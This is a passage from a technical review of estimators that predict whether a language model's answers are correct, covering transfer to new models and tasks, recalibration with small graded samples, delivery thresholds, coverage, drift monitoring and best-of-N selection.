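The average across the thirteen new models is 0.814, compared with 0.862 on the seven source models. The missing tag may explain some of that drop, since leaving it out lowers the score by 0.013 even on source models. The estimator did not do visibly better on new models from the same companies as the source models. The three OpenAI and Anthropic models average 0.798, and the other ten average 0.819.

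Hayes and colleagues state that no test question appears in the training data, but one of their test sets seems too large for that. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a 15% test split contains about 30, yet their sampling comparison with Llama 3.1 8B used 100 GPQA questions. Unless these came from the larger GPQA collection, Pinocchio had trained on other models' answers to most of them and could have learned how hard they were. The result for GPT-6 Astra is safer because it comes only from held-out questions, but it is less precise because it is based on only 380 answers. If about half of them were correct, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.76 to 0.85.

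### Which source models to train on

Transfer depended heavily on the choice of source models. Hayes and colleagues trained Pinocchio on three mixtures and tested each version on the same eleven unseen models. The training answer counts below are based on the assumption that each mixture used every answer available from its sources.

| Source models | Training answers | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
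| Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6, Kimi 3 | 19,505 | 0.649 |
| The same four and GPT-5-mini | 24,089 | 0.778 |
| All of these, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 | 32,419 | 0.814 |

Adding GPT-5-mini alone raised AUROC by 0.129. The amount of data also changed, but by less than a quarter, and Pinocchio gained only about 0.04 from all its training answers beyond the first 5,000. More data is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gain.

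An earlier experiment with three source models points the same way. It tested each model's answers with estimators trained only on the others:

| Target model | Trained on one other model | Trained on both others |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.741 and 0.658 | 0.877 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.715 and 0.687 | 0.861 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.693 and 0.776 | 0.790 |

The averages are 0.712 with one source and 0.843 with two. The paper emphasises a larger gain, to 0.878, but that comes from an estimator trained on all three models, including the target. Two sources also supply more answers than one, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of variety. Variety could plausibly help, though, because with one source model every question has one answer and one label, so an estimator can do well by learning which questions are hard. If a second model answers "Perkins" where the first answered "Presley", the question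 alone no longer predicts the label, and the estimator has to use the answer.

The weaker sources probably help most with weaker targets. Hayes and colleagues say that the improvement was especially clear for Mistral-7B, and most of the thirteen targets are open models much weaker than Claude Fable 5. An estimator trained only on the strongest models learns which questions those models can answer, which can mislead it about a weak one. The models in Pinocchio's main test set answered 64% of LiveBench questions correctly and 46% of the BBEH reasoning questions, a drop of 18 points. Llama 3.1 8B fell 50 points, from 53% to 3%, so its BBEH answers need far lower scores.

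Weak models' mistakes are usually easier to spot. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), fifteen models judged one another's solutions without training, and they rejected fewer wrong answers when a stronger model had written them. The probes in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* also did better on smaller models' text. Pinocchio with its full mixture shows no such pattern, with an average pooled AUROC of 0.818 on the five commercial models and 0.812 on the eight open ones. But pooled AUROC also depends on how widely accuracy varies between benchmarks, which could hide a difference.

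Developers more often face a new model that is stronger than all the old ones. There is little evidence for this case. Hayes and colleagues report only averages for the three mixtures, so we can't tell whether adding GPT-5-mini helped, hurt or made no difference for a model like GPT-6 Astra. Keeping older models' graded answers in the training set is still sensible, since they cost nothing more and clearly help with weaker targets.

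### Recalibrating on a hundred graded answers

If the estimator still ranks answers well on the new model, recalibration can correct its probabilities. The developer sends the new model about 100 questions, grades the answers and scores them with the estimator. The questions should come from actual use, because a recalibration map fitted on the wrong kind of question can be worse than none. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026), a simple map fitted on PopQA, a set of factual questions, raised the Brier score on MMLU from 0.233 to 0.439.

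The next step is to fit the map. Platt scaling has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and works well on the score's log-odds $z$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(az+b)}}, \qquad z = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

Changing $b$ moves all the scores up or down, and changing $a$ spreads them out or pulls them together. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, the scores stay as they are. If only the target's accuracy has changed, as in the Bayes' rule example, the right map has $a = 1$ and $b$ equal to the difference in log-odds. A developer with no graded answers could then set $b$ from a published accuracy on similar questions, though this is only a rough substitute.

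Here is an invented sample of 100 answers from a new model, in which the estimator gives only three different scores:

| Original score | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Recalibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 30 | 2 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 7 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The average score is 0.53, but only 29 answers are correct. The three values of $z$ are −1.39, 0 and 1.39. A program starts from $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, where the average cross-entropy loss is 0.67, and adjusts both numbers until the loss stops falling. It ends at $a = 0.92$ and $b = -1.26$, with a loss of 0.51. For an original score of 0.8, $az + b$ is $0.92 \times 1.39 - 1.26 = 0.02$, which gives a probability of 0.50. A later answer with a score of 0.9 would get 0.68.

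| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.24 | 0.235 | 0.74 |
| Recalibrated scores | 0.01 | 0.172 | 0.74 |
| 0.29 for every answer | 0.00 | 0.206 | 0.50 |

Before recalibration, the estimator had a worse Brier score than a constant prediction would have had, but afterwards its score was clearly better. These results overstate how well the recalibration map works because they come from the same answers used to fit it, so a developer should test it on other answers.

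AUROC doesn't change because, as long as $a$ is positive, a higher original score always gives a higher recalibrated one. If a wrong answer has a score of 0.8 and a correct one has 0.5, they become 0.50 and 0.22, and the wrong answer still ranks first. No choice of $b$ or positive $a$ can reverse that pair, and a negative $a$ would also reverse all the correctly ordered pairs. Isotonic regression creates ties, which slightly lowered Pinocchio's AUROC on three of its source models, from 0.874 to 0.866. Fixing the order requires information about the answers beyond their original scores.

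The map needs both parameters. Temperature scaling, which Mbacke and colleagues describe as a popular method, has only one, a constant that divides the log-odds. A score of 0.5 has log-odds of zero, so temperature scaling can't change it, but in the example it needs to fall to 0.22.

Hayes and colleagues recalibrated Pinocchio on 100 graded answers from each of four unseen models, and averaged the results over 25 random choices of those answers:

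| Target model | AUROC | ECE before | ECE, Platt scaling | ECE, isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.828 | 0.213 | 0.080 | 0.059 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.801 | 0.282 | 0.078 | 0.055 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.825 | 0.296 | 0.066 | 0.052 |
| Granite-4.1-30B | 0.793 | 0.251 | 0.081 | 0.062 |

The original probabilities were off by 21 to 30 percentage points on average, even though they ranked answers well. Adjusting them with 100 graded answers removed most of that error. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable with so small a sample, because an estimate of the new model's accuracy from 100 answers is typically off by about 3 percentage points. Halving that would take about 400 answers. All four targets are open models, so the size of the original error for a new commercial model is unknown.

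Recalibration isn't always worthwhile. Xiao, Patil and colleagues tried it on TriviaQA with eight target models, using estimators that were already well calibrated. Platt scaling raised ECE by 0.013 on average, while temperature scaling and a spline lowered it by less than 0.003. Some versions of Platt scaling use the score itself instead of its log-odds, so they can't leave good scores unchanged. This may be why Platt scaling raised ECE here and did worse than isotonic regression for Pinocchio.

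A developer should therefore compare the scores with the grades before fitting anything. The same sample also gives a rough first check of the ranking. With 100 answers, the 95% confidence interval for an AUROC of 0.80 is about 0.09 either way, and wider if few answers are correct. This is precise enough to detect a drop to 0.60, but not a drop to 0.75. If the ranking has become much worse, Hayes and colleagues recommend fine-tuning the estimator, which requires many more graded answers from the new model.

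## Moving the estimator to a new task

A deployed estimator almost always receives questions that differ from its training data, because users rarely ask benchmark questions. A developer who trained one on exam questions may want to use it on trivia or contract summaries.

The new task may cover subjects in which the estimator has not learned where the target model fails. The answers may have a different format, without cues such as option letters. The target model may be right more or less often, and a stricter grader may reject answers that the old one accepted. The estimator's base model may also contain less information about the material, such as many exam facts but nothing about a company's products. Recalibration can largely correct for a change in accuracy or in the grader's strictness, but it can't supply the missing information that the estimator needs to rank the answers.

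### From exam questions to trivia

In 2024 Ulmer and colleagues trained and tested each APRICOT estimator on the same dataset, and noted that new kinds of data remained a risk. Xiao, Patil and colleagues measured that risk by applying their multi-model estimator for MMLU to TriviaQA. The results appear to be for Llama 3.1 8B, one of the source models, so only the task was new.

| Estimator | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
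|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained P(True) | 0.827 | 0.155 | 0.839 |
| Single-model, trained on TriviaQA | 0.844 | 0.023 | 0.895 |
| Multi-model, trained on TriviaQA | 0.847 | 0.029 | 0.905 |
| Multi-model, trained on MMLU | 0.828 | 0.105 | 0.896 |
| Multi-model, trained on MMLU and recalibrated | 0.844 | 0.031 | 0.896 |

The MMLU estimator ranked trivia answers as well as an estimator trained on nearly 10,000 of Llama's own trivia answers. This comparison slightly favors the MMLU estimator, because it was trained on answers from eight models and the other on answers from only one. The MMLU estimator scored 0.009 lower than a multi-model estimator trained on TriviaQA. The score without training, which seems to come from the same Qwen3-8B base model, was 0.839. Training on exam questions therefore gave 0.057 of the 0.066 improvement that training on trivia gave.

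The probabilities transferred much less well, with an ECE of 0.105. Recalibrating on 5% of the TriviaQA data, about 700 graded answers, lowered the ECE to 0.031 and raised accuracy to match the single-model estimator's. AUROC stayed the same, so accuracy had been low only because some scores were on the wrong side of 0.5.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues conclude that their estimator transfers better to new model families than to new datasets. Their results support this for calibration, since the estimator stayed well calibrated on the two unseen models, but not for ranking. On both the unseen models and the unseen dataset, its AUROC was at least as high as that of a single-model estimator trained for the purpose.

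This transfer was also fairly easy, because both datasets mostly test knowledge that is common in a language model's training data, and a judge with reference answers graded both. The main differences were that the trivia questions had no answer options and that replies to them averaged 70 tokens, compared with 198 for the exam questions. The paper has no test in the opposite direction, from short trivia replies to long exam answers, and none on material that the estimator's base model doesn't know.

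### Training on several tasks

A developer who expects several kinds of question can train on all of them. Xiao, Patil and colleagues trained one multi-model estimator on MMLU and TriviaQA together and compared it with estimators trained on only the dataset being tested:

| Test set and target model | AUROC, one dataset | AUROC, both | ECE, one dataset | ECE, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.890 | 0.898 | 0.023 | 0.022 |
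| MMLU, Gemma 3 27B | 0.865 | 0.871 | 0.029 | 0.015 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.905 | 0.910 | 0.029 | 0.046 |
| TriviaQA, Gemma 3 27B | 0.881 | 0.892 | 0.028 | 0.029 |

The joint estimator ranked answers slightly better in every case, so a developer doesn't need a separate estimator for each of these tasks. It may have done better because it had about twice as many training examples. When Xiao, Patil and colleagues trained the MMLU estimator until its validation loss began to rise, its AUROC for Llama reached 0.912, a larger gain than joint training gave. They suggest that training on several datasets can improve prediction across datasets, but both test sets came from datasets in the training mixture, so it is still unknown whether training on two tasks helps with a third.

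For Spider, they trained new estimators on the dataset's own graded SQL queries, using six target models, so this experiment did not test transfer either. The multi-model estimator had an AUROC of 0.891 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.929 for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.838 and 0.901 for single-model estimators. The training method therefore works on both code and factual questions, provided the developer has graded code. They did not apply the MMLU estimator to Spider, which would have been a much harder test than TriviaQA because the answer format, the subject and the grading rule all change.

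### Leaving out five benchmarks at a time

Hayes and colleagues tested transfer to new tasks by dividing Pinocchio's 20 benchmarks into four groups of five. They trained four estimators, leaving out a different group each time. AUROC averaged 0.877 on the benchmarks an estimator had trained on and 0.875 on those it hadn't. They take this as a sign that no single domain is crucial.

These AUROCs are almost certainly pooled across benchmarks, so an estimator can score higher by telling hard benchmarks from easy ones. The next table shows how large this effect could be. Its last two columns are based on the main test set. One gives Pinocchio's average AUROC within the five benchmarks after training on all 20, and the other gives the pooled AUROC from using each benchmark's accuracy as the score for all its answers.

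| Excluded benchmarks | AUROC when excluded | Average within benchmarks | Benchmark accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, HallusionBench, MathVerse, MM-Vet, VizWiz | 0.866 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (text), MMMU, MMStar, OmniMath, SimpleQA | 0.885 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| BBEH, CharXiv, MathVision, MathVista, RealWorldQA | 0.876 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| ARC-AGI, ChemBench, Humanity's Last Exam (images), LiveBench, PRBench | 0.872 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

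Pinocchio's AUROC on benchmark groups excluded from training is highest for the group with SimpleQA and the text version of Humanity's Last Exam, although it does worst within those benchmarks even after training on them. The group's AUROC is probably high because accuracy in it ranges from 17% to 88%, so most pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer come from benchmarks of very different difficulty.

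An estimator can recognise a hard benchmark without having trained on it, because expert questions look difficult and Pinocchio's prompt normally includes the benchmark's name, which the base model may have learned to associate with hard questions during pretraining. Hayes and colleagues don't say whether they removed the names in this experiment. The names could matter, since Pinocchio did worse without the benchmark tag in the earlier test.

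Most excluded benchmarks also had closely related benchmarks in the training data. When the text version of Humanity's Last Exam was excluded, the image version was included, and vice versa. MathVerse was excluded while MathVista and MathVision, two other sets of visual mathematics problems, were included. GPQA, which contains chemistry questions, was excluded while ChemBench was included. The experiment therefore shows that Pinocchio hasn't merely memorised the accuracy of each benchmark, but it provides little evidence about whether Pinocchio can find errors within an unfamiliar kind of task.

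The target models also stayed the same, and the tests on thirteen unseen models used familiar benchmarks. None of these experiments combines a new model with a new task, although operators who adopt Pinocchio for a newly released model will usually face both together.

### Leaving out a whole domain

A second experiment, near the end of the paper's appendix, also excludes related benchmarks from training. Hayes and colleagues divided the benchmarks into four domain groups, left one group out of training at a time, and tested the estimator on that group. They then recalibrated it with about 100 graded answers from the same domain.

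| Scores on the excluded domain | ECE |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.271 |
| Platt scaling | 0.050 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.080 |
| Isotonic regression, with the target's verbalized confidence | 0.065 |

The original probabilities were off by 27 percentage points on average, about as much as on the unseen open models in the previous section. Recalibration again removed most of the error. Platt scaling did better than isotonic regression, the opposite of the result for unseen models, so a developer should try both. The ECEs are pooled over the four domains, which can make them too low because, for example, overconfidence in mathematics and underconfidence in science can cancel when the answers fall in the same bin.

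The paper reports that AUROC was lower on excluded domains than on excluded models, and that recalibration didn't restore it, but gives no figure. That figure is the most important number missing from the evidence on transfer, because it would show how much ranking ability depends on having related tasks in the training data. Without it, the 0.002 gap in the first experiment looks more reassuring than it is.

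Pinocchio's "healthcare" and "finance" results don't show how well it transfers to a new task, because they reuse benchmarks from its training mixture. The healthcare set combines ChemBench, MMMU, Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and SimpleQA, and Pinocchio's AUROC on it is 0.898. In the main test set, its AUROC on each of these benchmarks is at most 0.773. The healthcare set also has 1,006 answers, about twice as many as the main test set has from those benchmarks, so it may include questions that Pinocchio was trained on. The same is true of the finance set.

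Judging generated images is a clearer case of a new task. The estimator had to judge whether a picture matched the prompt given to an image generator. On 3,750 human-labelled examples, its AUROC was 0.736 without further training and 0.953 after training on examples from other image generators. Hayes and colleagues didn't test the original Qwen3-VL on the same pictures. That model can already compare images with descriptions, so Pinocchio's training on graded answers may have contributed little to the 0.736.

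### What carries over between tasks

In both projects, an estimator's scores can be badly miscalibrated on a new task, and a modest graded sample largely repairs them. The results on ranking differ because the new tasks differ in how far they are from the training data. Moving from exam questions to trivia hardly affected the ranking, while removing a whole domain from the training data made it worse by an unknown amount. The estimator seems to retain the base model's knowledge, a tendency to check answers against it, and a general ability to recognize hard questions. It has to learn the target model's particular mistakes on a new subject from new data.

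Faulkner and colleagues ran a stricter test in their study of guardrail classifiers. They left out each of 13 datasets in turn, calculated AUROC and ECE within the missing dataset, and averaged the results. The ranges below cover three guardrails:

| Estimator | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B, fine-tuned | 0.732–0.781 | 0.206–0.230 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 0.647–0.745 | 0.223–0.237 |
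| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 0.554–0.693 | 0.263–0.298 |
| Small network on text embeddings | 0.688–0.711 | 0.253–0.276 |

These average scores are well below Pinocchio's 0.875, and results vary widely between datasets. Even Phi-4 did better on only seven to nine of the 13 datasets, depending on the guardrail, than a baseline that trusts every decision. The task is hard partly because a guardrail answers only yes or no, which leaves the estimator no reasoning to read. In other ways the test was easier than it looks. If a dataset contains only attacks, every "attack" decision is right and every "benign" decision is wrong, so an estimator that always trusts "attack" more would rank the decisions perfectly without reading the inputs.

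A calibrator that never sees the text shows one possible reason why probabilities transfer badly. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026) describes a small calibrator for a language model that classifies texts after seeing a few labelled examples in its prompt. At each example, the calibrator receives the model's two highest label probabilities, whether the previous prediction was right, and the probability the model gave to the previous true label. It uses this record to estimate the chance that the final prediction is correct.

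The calibrator was trained on three models and ten tasks and tested on eight other tasks. Across three unseen open models, it lowered ECE from 0.181 to 0.054. Adding embeddings of the texts to its input raised ECE to 0.085. Scrambling the order of the embeddings' dimensions during training, so that the calibrator couldn't memorise subjects, lowered it to 0.057. Text that helps an estimator rank answers may therefore also make its probabilities depend on the subjects it was trained on.

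The method handles only classification and needs label probabilities, or about 20 sampled replies to approximate them, so it can't replace an external estimator for free-text answers. But it suggests giving an estimator a short record of the target model's recent successes and failures on the new task, alongside the question and answer. Xiao, Patil and colleagues did something similar by putting graded examples in the prompt of an untrained judge, but they did not combine such examples with a fine-tuned estimator on a new dataset.

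A convincing test of task transfer would exclude from training every benchmark that shares a subject or source with the test task, remove the benchmark names, and include at least one new target model. It would report AUROC within each excluded benchmark and ECE before recalibration. On the same answers, it would also compare the estimator with the base model without any training, to show what the base model could already do, and with an estimator trained on the new task, to show what the developer loses by not collecting new grades.

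Anyone moving the estimator to a new task has to grade some answers from that task anyway. Mbacke and colleagues point out that people deploying a confidence score must first evaluate it on the relevant data, and can then use the same labels to improve it.

### Answers that are neither right nor wrong

All of this assumes that a grader can decide whether an answer is correct. Ulmer and colleagues note that summaries, translations and open-ended text have no simple test of correctness, and Hayes and colleagues limit Pinocchio to tasks that can be graded automatically.

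Long answers are the mildest case. An answer with 20 factual statements, each 98% likely to be true, has only a 67% chance of being entirely true if the errors are independent. The reader can't tell from a single low score which statement to check. An estimator can score each statement separately, as the detector of hallucinated entities in the previous section does for names and similar details, but this requires labels for the individual statements.

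Rubrics allow partial credit, so training an estimator on correctness labels requires a cut-off for counting a reply as correct. Suppose a good reply to a legal question should cover ten points, and the target model covers each independently with a probability of 0.8. Then 88% of replies count as correct if the cut-off is seven points, but only 38% if it is nine. An estimator trained with one cut-off would therefore be badly miscalibrated under the other, even though the replies are the same.

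Five of Pinocchio's 20 benchmarks use rubrics, including PRBench, which has professional questions in law and finance with rubrics written by experts. Pinocchio's AUROC on PRBench was 0.775, based on 78 answers, only 18 of them incorrect. In a separate error analysis, between 17% and 22% of the incorrect answers on PRBench, ChemBench and GPQA had scores above 0.8. An estimator without the specialist knowledge to check an answer can evidently give it a high score even when it is wrong.

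For a summary, "correct" usually means faithful to the source, so the estimator needs the source as input. Neither Pinocchio nor APRICOT could check a summary of a long contract without a larger input limit and new training data.

Open-ended advice is harder still, because competent people may disagree about it. A developer could ask several experts whether they would accept each reply and train the estimator to predict the share who say yes. That share is a meaningful probability, and operators can check the estimator's calibration against it, but it measures approval rather than correctness. An estimator trained this way resembles the reward models used in preference training and may learn the same bias toward confident answers.

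### Reasoning steps, agent actions and other languages

Hayes and colleagues also tried Pinocchio on single steps of a target model's reasoning. Its AUROC was 0.53, close to guessing. They conclude that its signal applies to whole responses.

Pinocchio's training labels provide little information about individual steps. Suppose a solution has ten steps, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, and any wrong step makes the answer wrong. About 60% of the answers are then right, and the average wrong answer still contains almost nine correct steps. An estimator trained on whole answers has no labels that distinguish those steps from the wrong ones.

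Even so, 0.53 is surprisingly low. In this example, an estimator with Pinocchio's overall AUROC of 0.863 could reach about 0.73 by giving every step the score of the complete answer, because wrong steps occur only in wrong answers. Pinocchio may have done worse because it received steps without the rest of the solution, an input unlike anything in its training data. The paper doesn't describe the set-up, so it isn't clear whether a different prompt would help or whether the estimator needs labelled steps.

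An AI agent's actions, such as editing a file or sending an email, can be hard to label as right or wrong. Whether an action was right may depend on what happens many steps later, and several different actions may be acceptable. The estimator would also need the state of the task as input, which can be far longer than a benchmark question. Hayes and colleagues describe a system that carries out an agent's actions only when Pinocchio's score is high, but they test it on the same benchmark answers as before, so the result doesn't show that Pinocchio works on actions.

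*Proxy Confidence* (2026) proposes checking a black-box agent's actions with the token probabilities of a second model, without training. It argues that the usual confidence signals fail because the agent's internals are hidden and its behaviour is nearly deterministic. If an agent chooses the same action every time, repeated sampling can't reveal doubt, but a second model can still assign that action a low probability. This method needs no graded actions, but it can't learn from the agent's past failures as a trained estimator can.

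Pinocchio's training data is entirely in English, as are the main datasets behind the other two projects. Its base model can read other languages, so some of its ability to rank answers may carry over, but the target model's accuracy and the wording of its mistakes may change. A developer with Spanish-speaking users would need graded Spanish answers to test this, and should calculate AUROC and ECE on them separately because a mostly English test set could hide a failure in Spanish.

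## Setting thresholds and watching for failures

An operator with an estimator still has to decide which answers to deliver, and that depends on what right and wrong answers are worth. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to the user, a wrong one costs 9, and withholding an answer is worth 0. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, delivering it is worth, on average,

$$p - 9(1-p) = 10p - 9$$

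This is positive only when $p$ is above 0.9, so the operator should deliver answers above that threshold and withhold the rest. If a right answer is worth $b$, a wrong one costs $c$ and withholding is worth $w$, the threshold is

$$t = \frac{c + w}{b + c}$$

Withholding the model's answer has positive value if a human expert answers instead. If the expert's answer is worth 0.5 after subtracting the cost of their time, the threshold in the example rises to 0.95.

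Mbacke and colleagues prefer calibrated probabilities to scores that merely correlate with correctness, partly because probabilities can be used in calculations like this one. But the rule leads to bad decisions if the probabilities are wrong. Suppose answers that score just above 0.9 are right only 75% of the time. Delivering 100 of them gives 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones, worth 75 − 225 = −150, while withholding them all would be worth 0. Recalibration would lower their scores to about 0.75, and the operator would then withhold them. Scores that are too low make the operator withhold answers that should be delivered. An answer that scores 0.8 but has a 95% chance of being right would be worth 0.5 on average if delivered.

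### Error limits and cost thresholds

An operator can limit the share of delivered answers that are wrong, instead of working out costs. This can lead to a different threshold, because the limit applies to delivered answers on average, while the cost rule applies to each one.

For 1,006 answers to medical and scientific benchmark questions, Hayes and colleagues report how many Pinocchio would deliver at several thresholds and how many of those would be wrong. The counts below come from their rounded percentages, and the last column uses the values from the example above.

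| Threshold | Answers delivered | Wrong | Share wrong | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 272 | 11 | 4.1% | +162 |
| 0.8 | 342 | 26 | 7.7% | +82 |
| 0.7 | 433 | 45 | 10.4% | −17 |
| 0.6 | 503 | 66 | 13.2% | −157 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 adds about 70 answers, of which about 15, more than a fifth, are wrong. An operator with an 8% error limit would accept this change even though it halves the total value. When choosing between two thresholds, an operator should therefore look at the answers that score between them.

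### Measured coverage

Coverage is the share of answers that a system delivers. Xiao, Patil and colleagues report that, at a 5% error rate, their multi-model estimator allowed 30.0% more coverage than Llama 3 70B's own confidence and 10.8% more than a single-model estimator. They don't say whether these are percentage points or relative increases. Percentage points are more likely, because a relative increase would mean that Llama's own confidence reached 77% of the estimator's coverage, which is hard to believe of scores with an AUROC of 0.584. If they are percentage points, the estimator would deliver about 300 more answers per thousand questions than Llama's own confidence.

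Hayes and colleagues measured Pinocchio's coverage for three target models:

| Error rate among delivered answers | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 5% | 14.4% | 16.8% | 21.3% |
| At most 10% | 29.3% | 35.2% | 26.9% |

At the stricter limit, an operator would withhold around four-fifths of the answers. The test questions are hard, though. Only 52% of the answers were correct, so even with a perfect estimator, the operator could deliver only about 55% of all answers at a 5% error rate. Coverage would be higher on easier questions.

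The figures at 5% are also imprecise. For GPT-5-mini, 14.4% is roughly 94 answers, of which at most four were wrong, so the true error rate could plausibly be from 1% to 10%. Hayes and colleagues don't mention a separate sample for choosing the thresholds. If they used the test answers, the reported coverage is slightly higher than an operator should expect.

Pinocchio's best F1 for flagging wrong answers was 0.782, compared with 0.650 for stated confidence combined with answer length. By this measure, the combined baseline did no better than flagging every answer, which would give an F1 of about 0.65 because nearly half the answers are wrong.

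### Human review

An operator can send low-scoring answers to human reviewers instead of withholding them. Hayes and colleagues report that reviewers who start with the lowest scores must check about 79% of the answers to reach 95% "system accuracy", compared with 100% if they choose answers at random. The paper doesn't define system accuracy.

The figures don't fit the obvious definition, in which reviewers correct every error they see and system accuracy covers all answers. Under that definition, random review would need to cover only about 90% of the answers, which would leave a tenth of the original 48% error rate. Review in order of score would need to cover at most 57% to 66%, depending on the target model, because Pinocchio put the other 34% to 43% in a high-confidence group that was 88% to 90% accurate. If reviewers corrected every error outside that group, 3.5% to 4.9% of all answers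 would still be wrong.

Real reviewers miss some errors. If they missed one in ten, random review would need to cover nearly every answer, so a similar assumption may explain the published figures. An operator should measure how many errors reviewers catch before deciding how many to hire.

### Illustrative costs in medicine and finance

Hayes and colleagues also estimate savings for a telehealth service and a financial analysis tool. They measure the scores and errors on benchmark answers but, as they acknowledge, assume the costs.

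In the medical example, a physician's review costs \$25, a nurse's costs \$10 and an automatic reply costs \$0.50. Routing by score lowers the cost of 1,006 questions from \$25,150 to \$11,654, but 26 wrong answers go out automatically, and the calculation leaves out the cost of those errors. The saving is about \$519 per error, so sending every question to a physician is cheaper if a wrong medical answer costs more than that on average and physicians would have caught all 26. In the financial example, the saving is \$36,256 with 27 wrong automatic answers, or about \$1,343 per error, and a bad trade could easily cost more than that.

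### Pinocchio's worst errors

Among the 1,953 test answers, 48 were wrong despite a score above 0.9, and 68 were right despite a score below 0.1. The 48 confident errors are 2.5% of the test set, but an operator who sets the threshold at 0.9 needs the error rate among answers that score above it. The coverage results suggest that this rate was between 5% and 10%, because 48 falls between the error counts they imply at those two limits: about 17 of roughly 340 delivered answers at 5%, and about 60 of 600 at 10%.

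Four visual benchmarks (RealWorldQA, VizWiz, MMStar and CharXiv) account for 23 of the 48 confident errors but less than a quarter of the test answers. In these cases the target model typically gave a fluent, plausible answer that didn't match the image. Pinocchio receives the image too, so it probably either misread it or relied too much on the text. An operator could require a higher score for questions about images, or send them all to a reviewer.

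Many of the 68 correct answers with very low scores are terse or oddly formatted. Nine of the 68 come from SimpleQA, and eight each from RealWorldQA and MM-Vet. Hayes and colleagues caution that shortness may not cause the low scores. An operator could test this by asking the target model for full sentences and scoring the new replies. The problem is worse on very hard questions. On the two versions of Humanity's Last Exam, between 50% and 63% of the few correct answers scored below 0.2, so a threshold would withhold most of the answers that users would find hardest to get elsewhere.

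### When the target model changes

A provider can change the model behind an interface without changing the model's name. To detect this, an operator can send the same 200 questions with known answers every week and compare the accuracy and confidence scores with those from earlier weeks.

The average score is useful for detecting changes because it needs no grading, but it can't show what has changed. The hedging test showed that Pinocchio's average can fall just because the replies hedge more. When the average moves, the operator should grade some new answers before changing the threshold.

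A fixed set of questions can't reveal a change in what users ask, so the operator also needs to grade a random sample of real traffic. The sample should include withheld answers, because otherwise the operator can't tell how many correct answers the threshold is blocking. With 200 graded answers from above the threshold and a true accuracy of 95%, the measured accuracy would usually be between 92% and 98%. That is precise enough to detect a fall to 90% most of the time.

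### When the questions change

An estimator can be calibrated on average and still be wrong about each kind of question. Suppose answers that score 0.9 are right 95% of the time on billing questions and 75% of the time on contract questions. If three-quarters of these answers are about billing, 90% of them are right overall. If the share about contracts grows to half, only 85% are right, even though neither the estimator nor the target model has changed. With the costs above, each delivered answer then loses 0.5 on average. Grading answers by topic would reveal the weakness on contracts before the mix shifted.

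The opposite mistake is to conclude that an estimator has become worse when only the mix of errors has changed. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, show how this can happen with a verifier that checks one part of a task. In one test, a language model solved school mathematics problems and had to box each answer, and the verifier checked only the box. At first, 84% of the failures had no proper box, and the verifier's AUROC for predicting overall success was 0.92. After further training, the model almost always used the box, so 96% of the remaining failures were mathematical. The AUROC fell to 0.51, although the verifier could still tell correct answers from unboxed ones almost perfectly.

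An estimator of overall correctness can have a milder version of this problem. Suppose its AUROC is 0.95 when the wrong answers contain obvious mistakes and 0.60 when they contain subtle ones. If the two kinds are equally common, its overall AUROC is 0.775. If a better target model makes only one obvious mistake for every nine subtle ones, the overall AUROC falls to 0.635, even if the estimator is as good as before on each kind.

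Retraining an estimator only on an improved model's answers can make it worse, because those answers contain few obvious mistakes to learn from. When Cieślak and Łubiński retrained a verifier on overall success using an improved model's outputs, it became worse at its own part of the task in every paired comparison. Keeping enough of the relevant failures in the training data prevented this. An operator should therefore sort errors by type, calculate AUROC for each type, and keep old mistakes in both the training and test sets.

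### Choosing the answer with the highest score

An operator can also sample several answers to a question and deliver the one with the highest score. This usually helps when there are few candidates, but it favours answers that the estimator overrates.

Suppose a target model is right 60% of the time. Its right answers score 0.90 and most of its wrong ones score 0.20, but 2% of all its answers contain a convincing mistake and score 0.99. The estimator's AUROC is 0.95. If the samples are independent, these are the results of choosing the highest score:

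| Answers sampled | Average score of the chosen answer | Chosen answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 60% |
| 4 | 0.89 | 90% |
| 16 | 0.92 | 72% |
| 64 | 0.97 | 27% |

The system chooses a convincing mistake whenever one appears among the $N$ answers. If 2% of answers are convincing mistakes, the chance of this is $1 - 0.98^N$, which is 8% for four answers and 73% for 64. As $N$ grows, the average score keeps rising while accuracy falls, so an operator who watches only the scores would think the system was improving. The operator would find the mistakes much faster by grading the chosen answers than by grading a random sample, since 100 random answers would contain only about two.

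Real failures of this kind seem less common than the example might suggest. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, tested 13 learned reward models on five tasks, with 32 candidate answers per question. The top-scoring eighth of answers was right less often than average in only six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all on the same programming benchmark. With three of the reward models, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs gave a correct one 8 to 17 percentage points less often than choosing at random.

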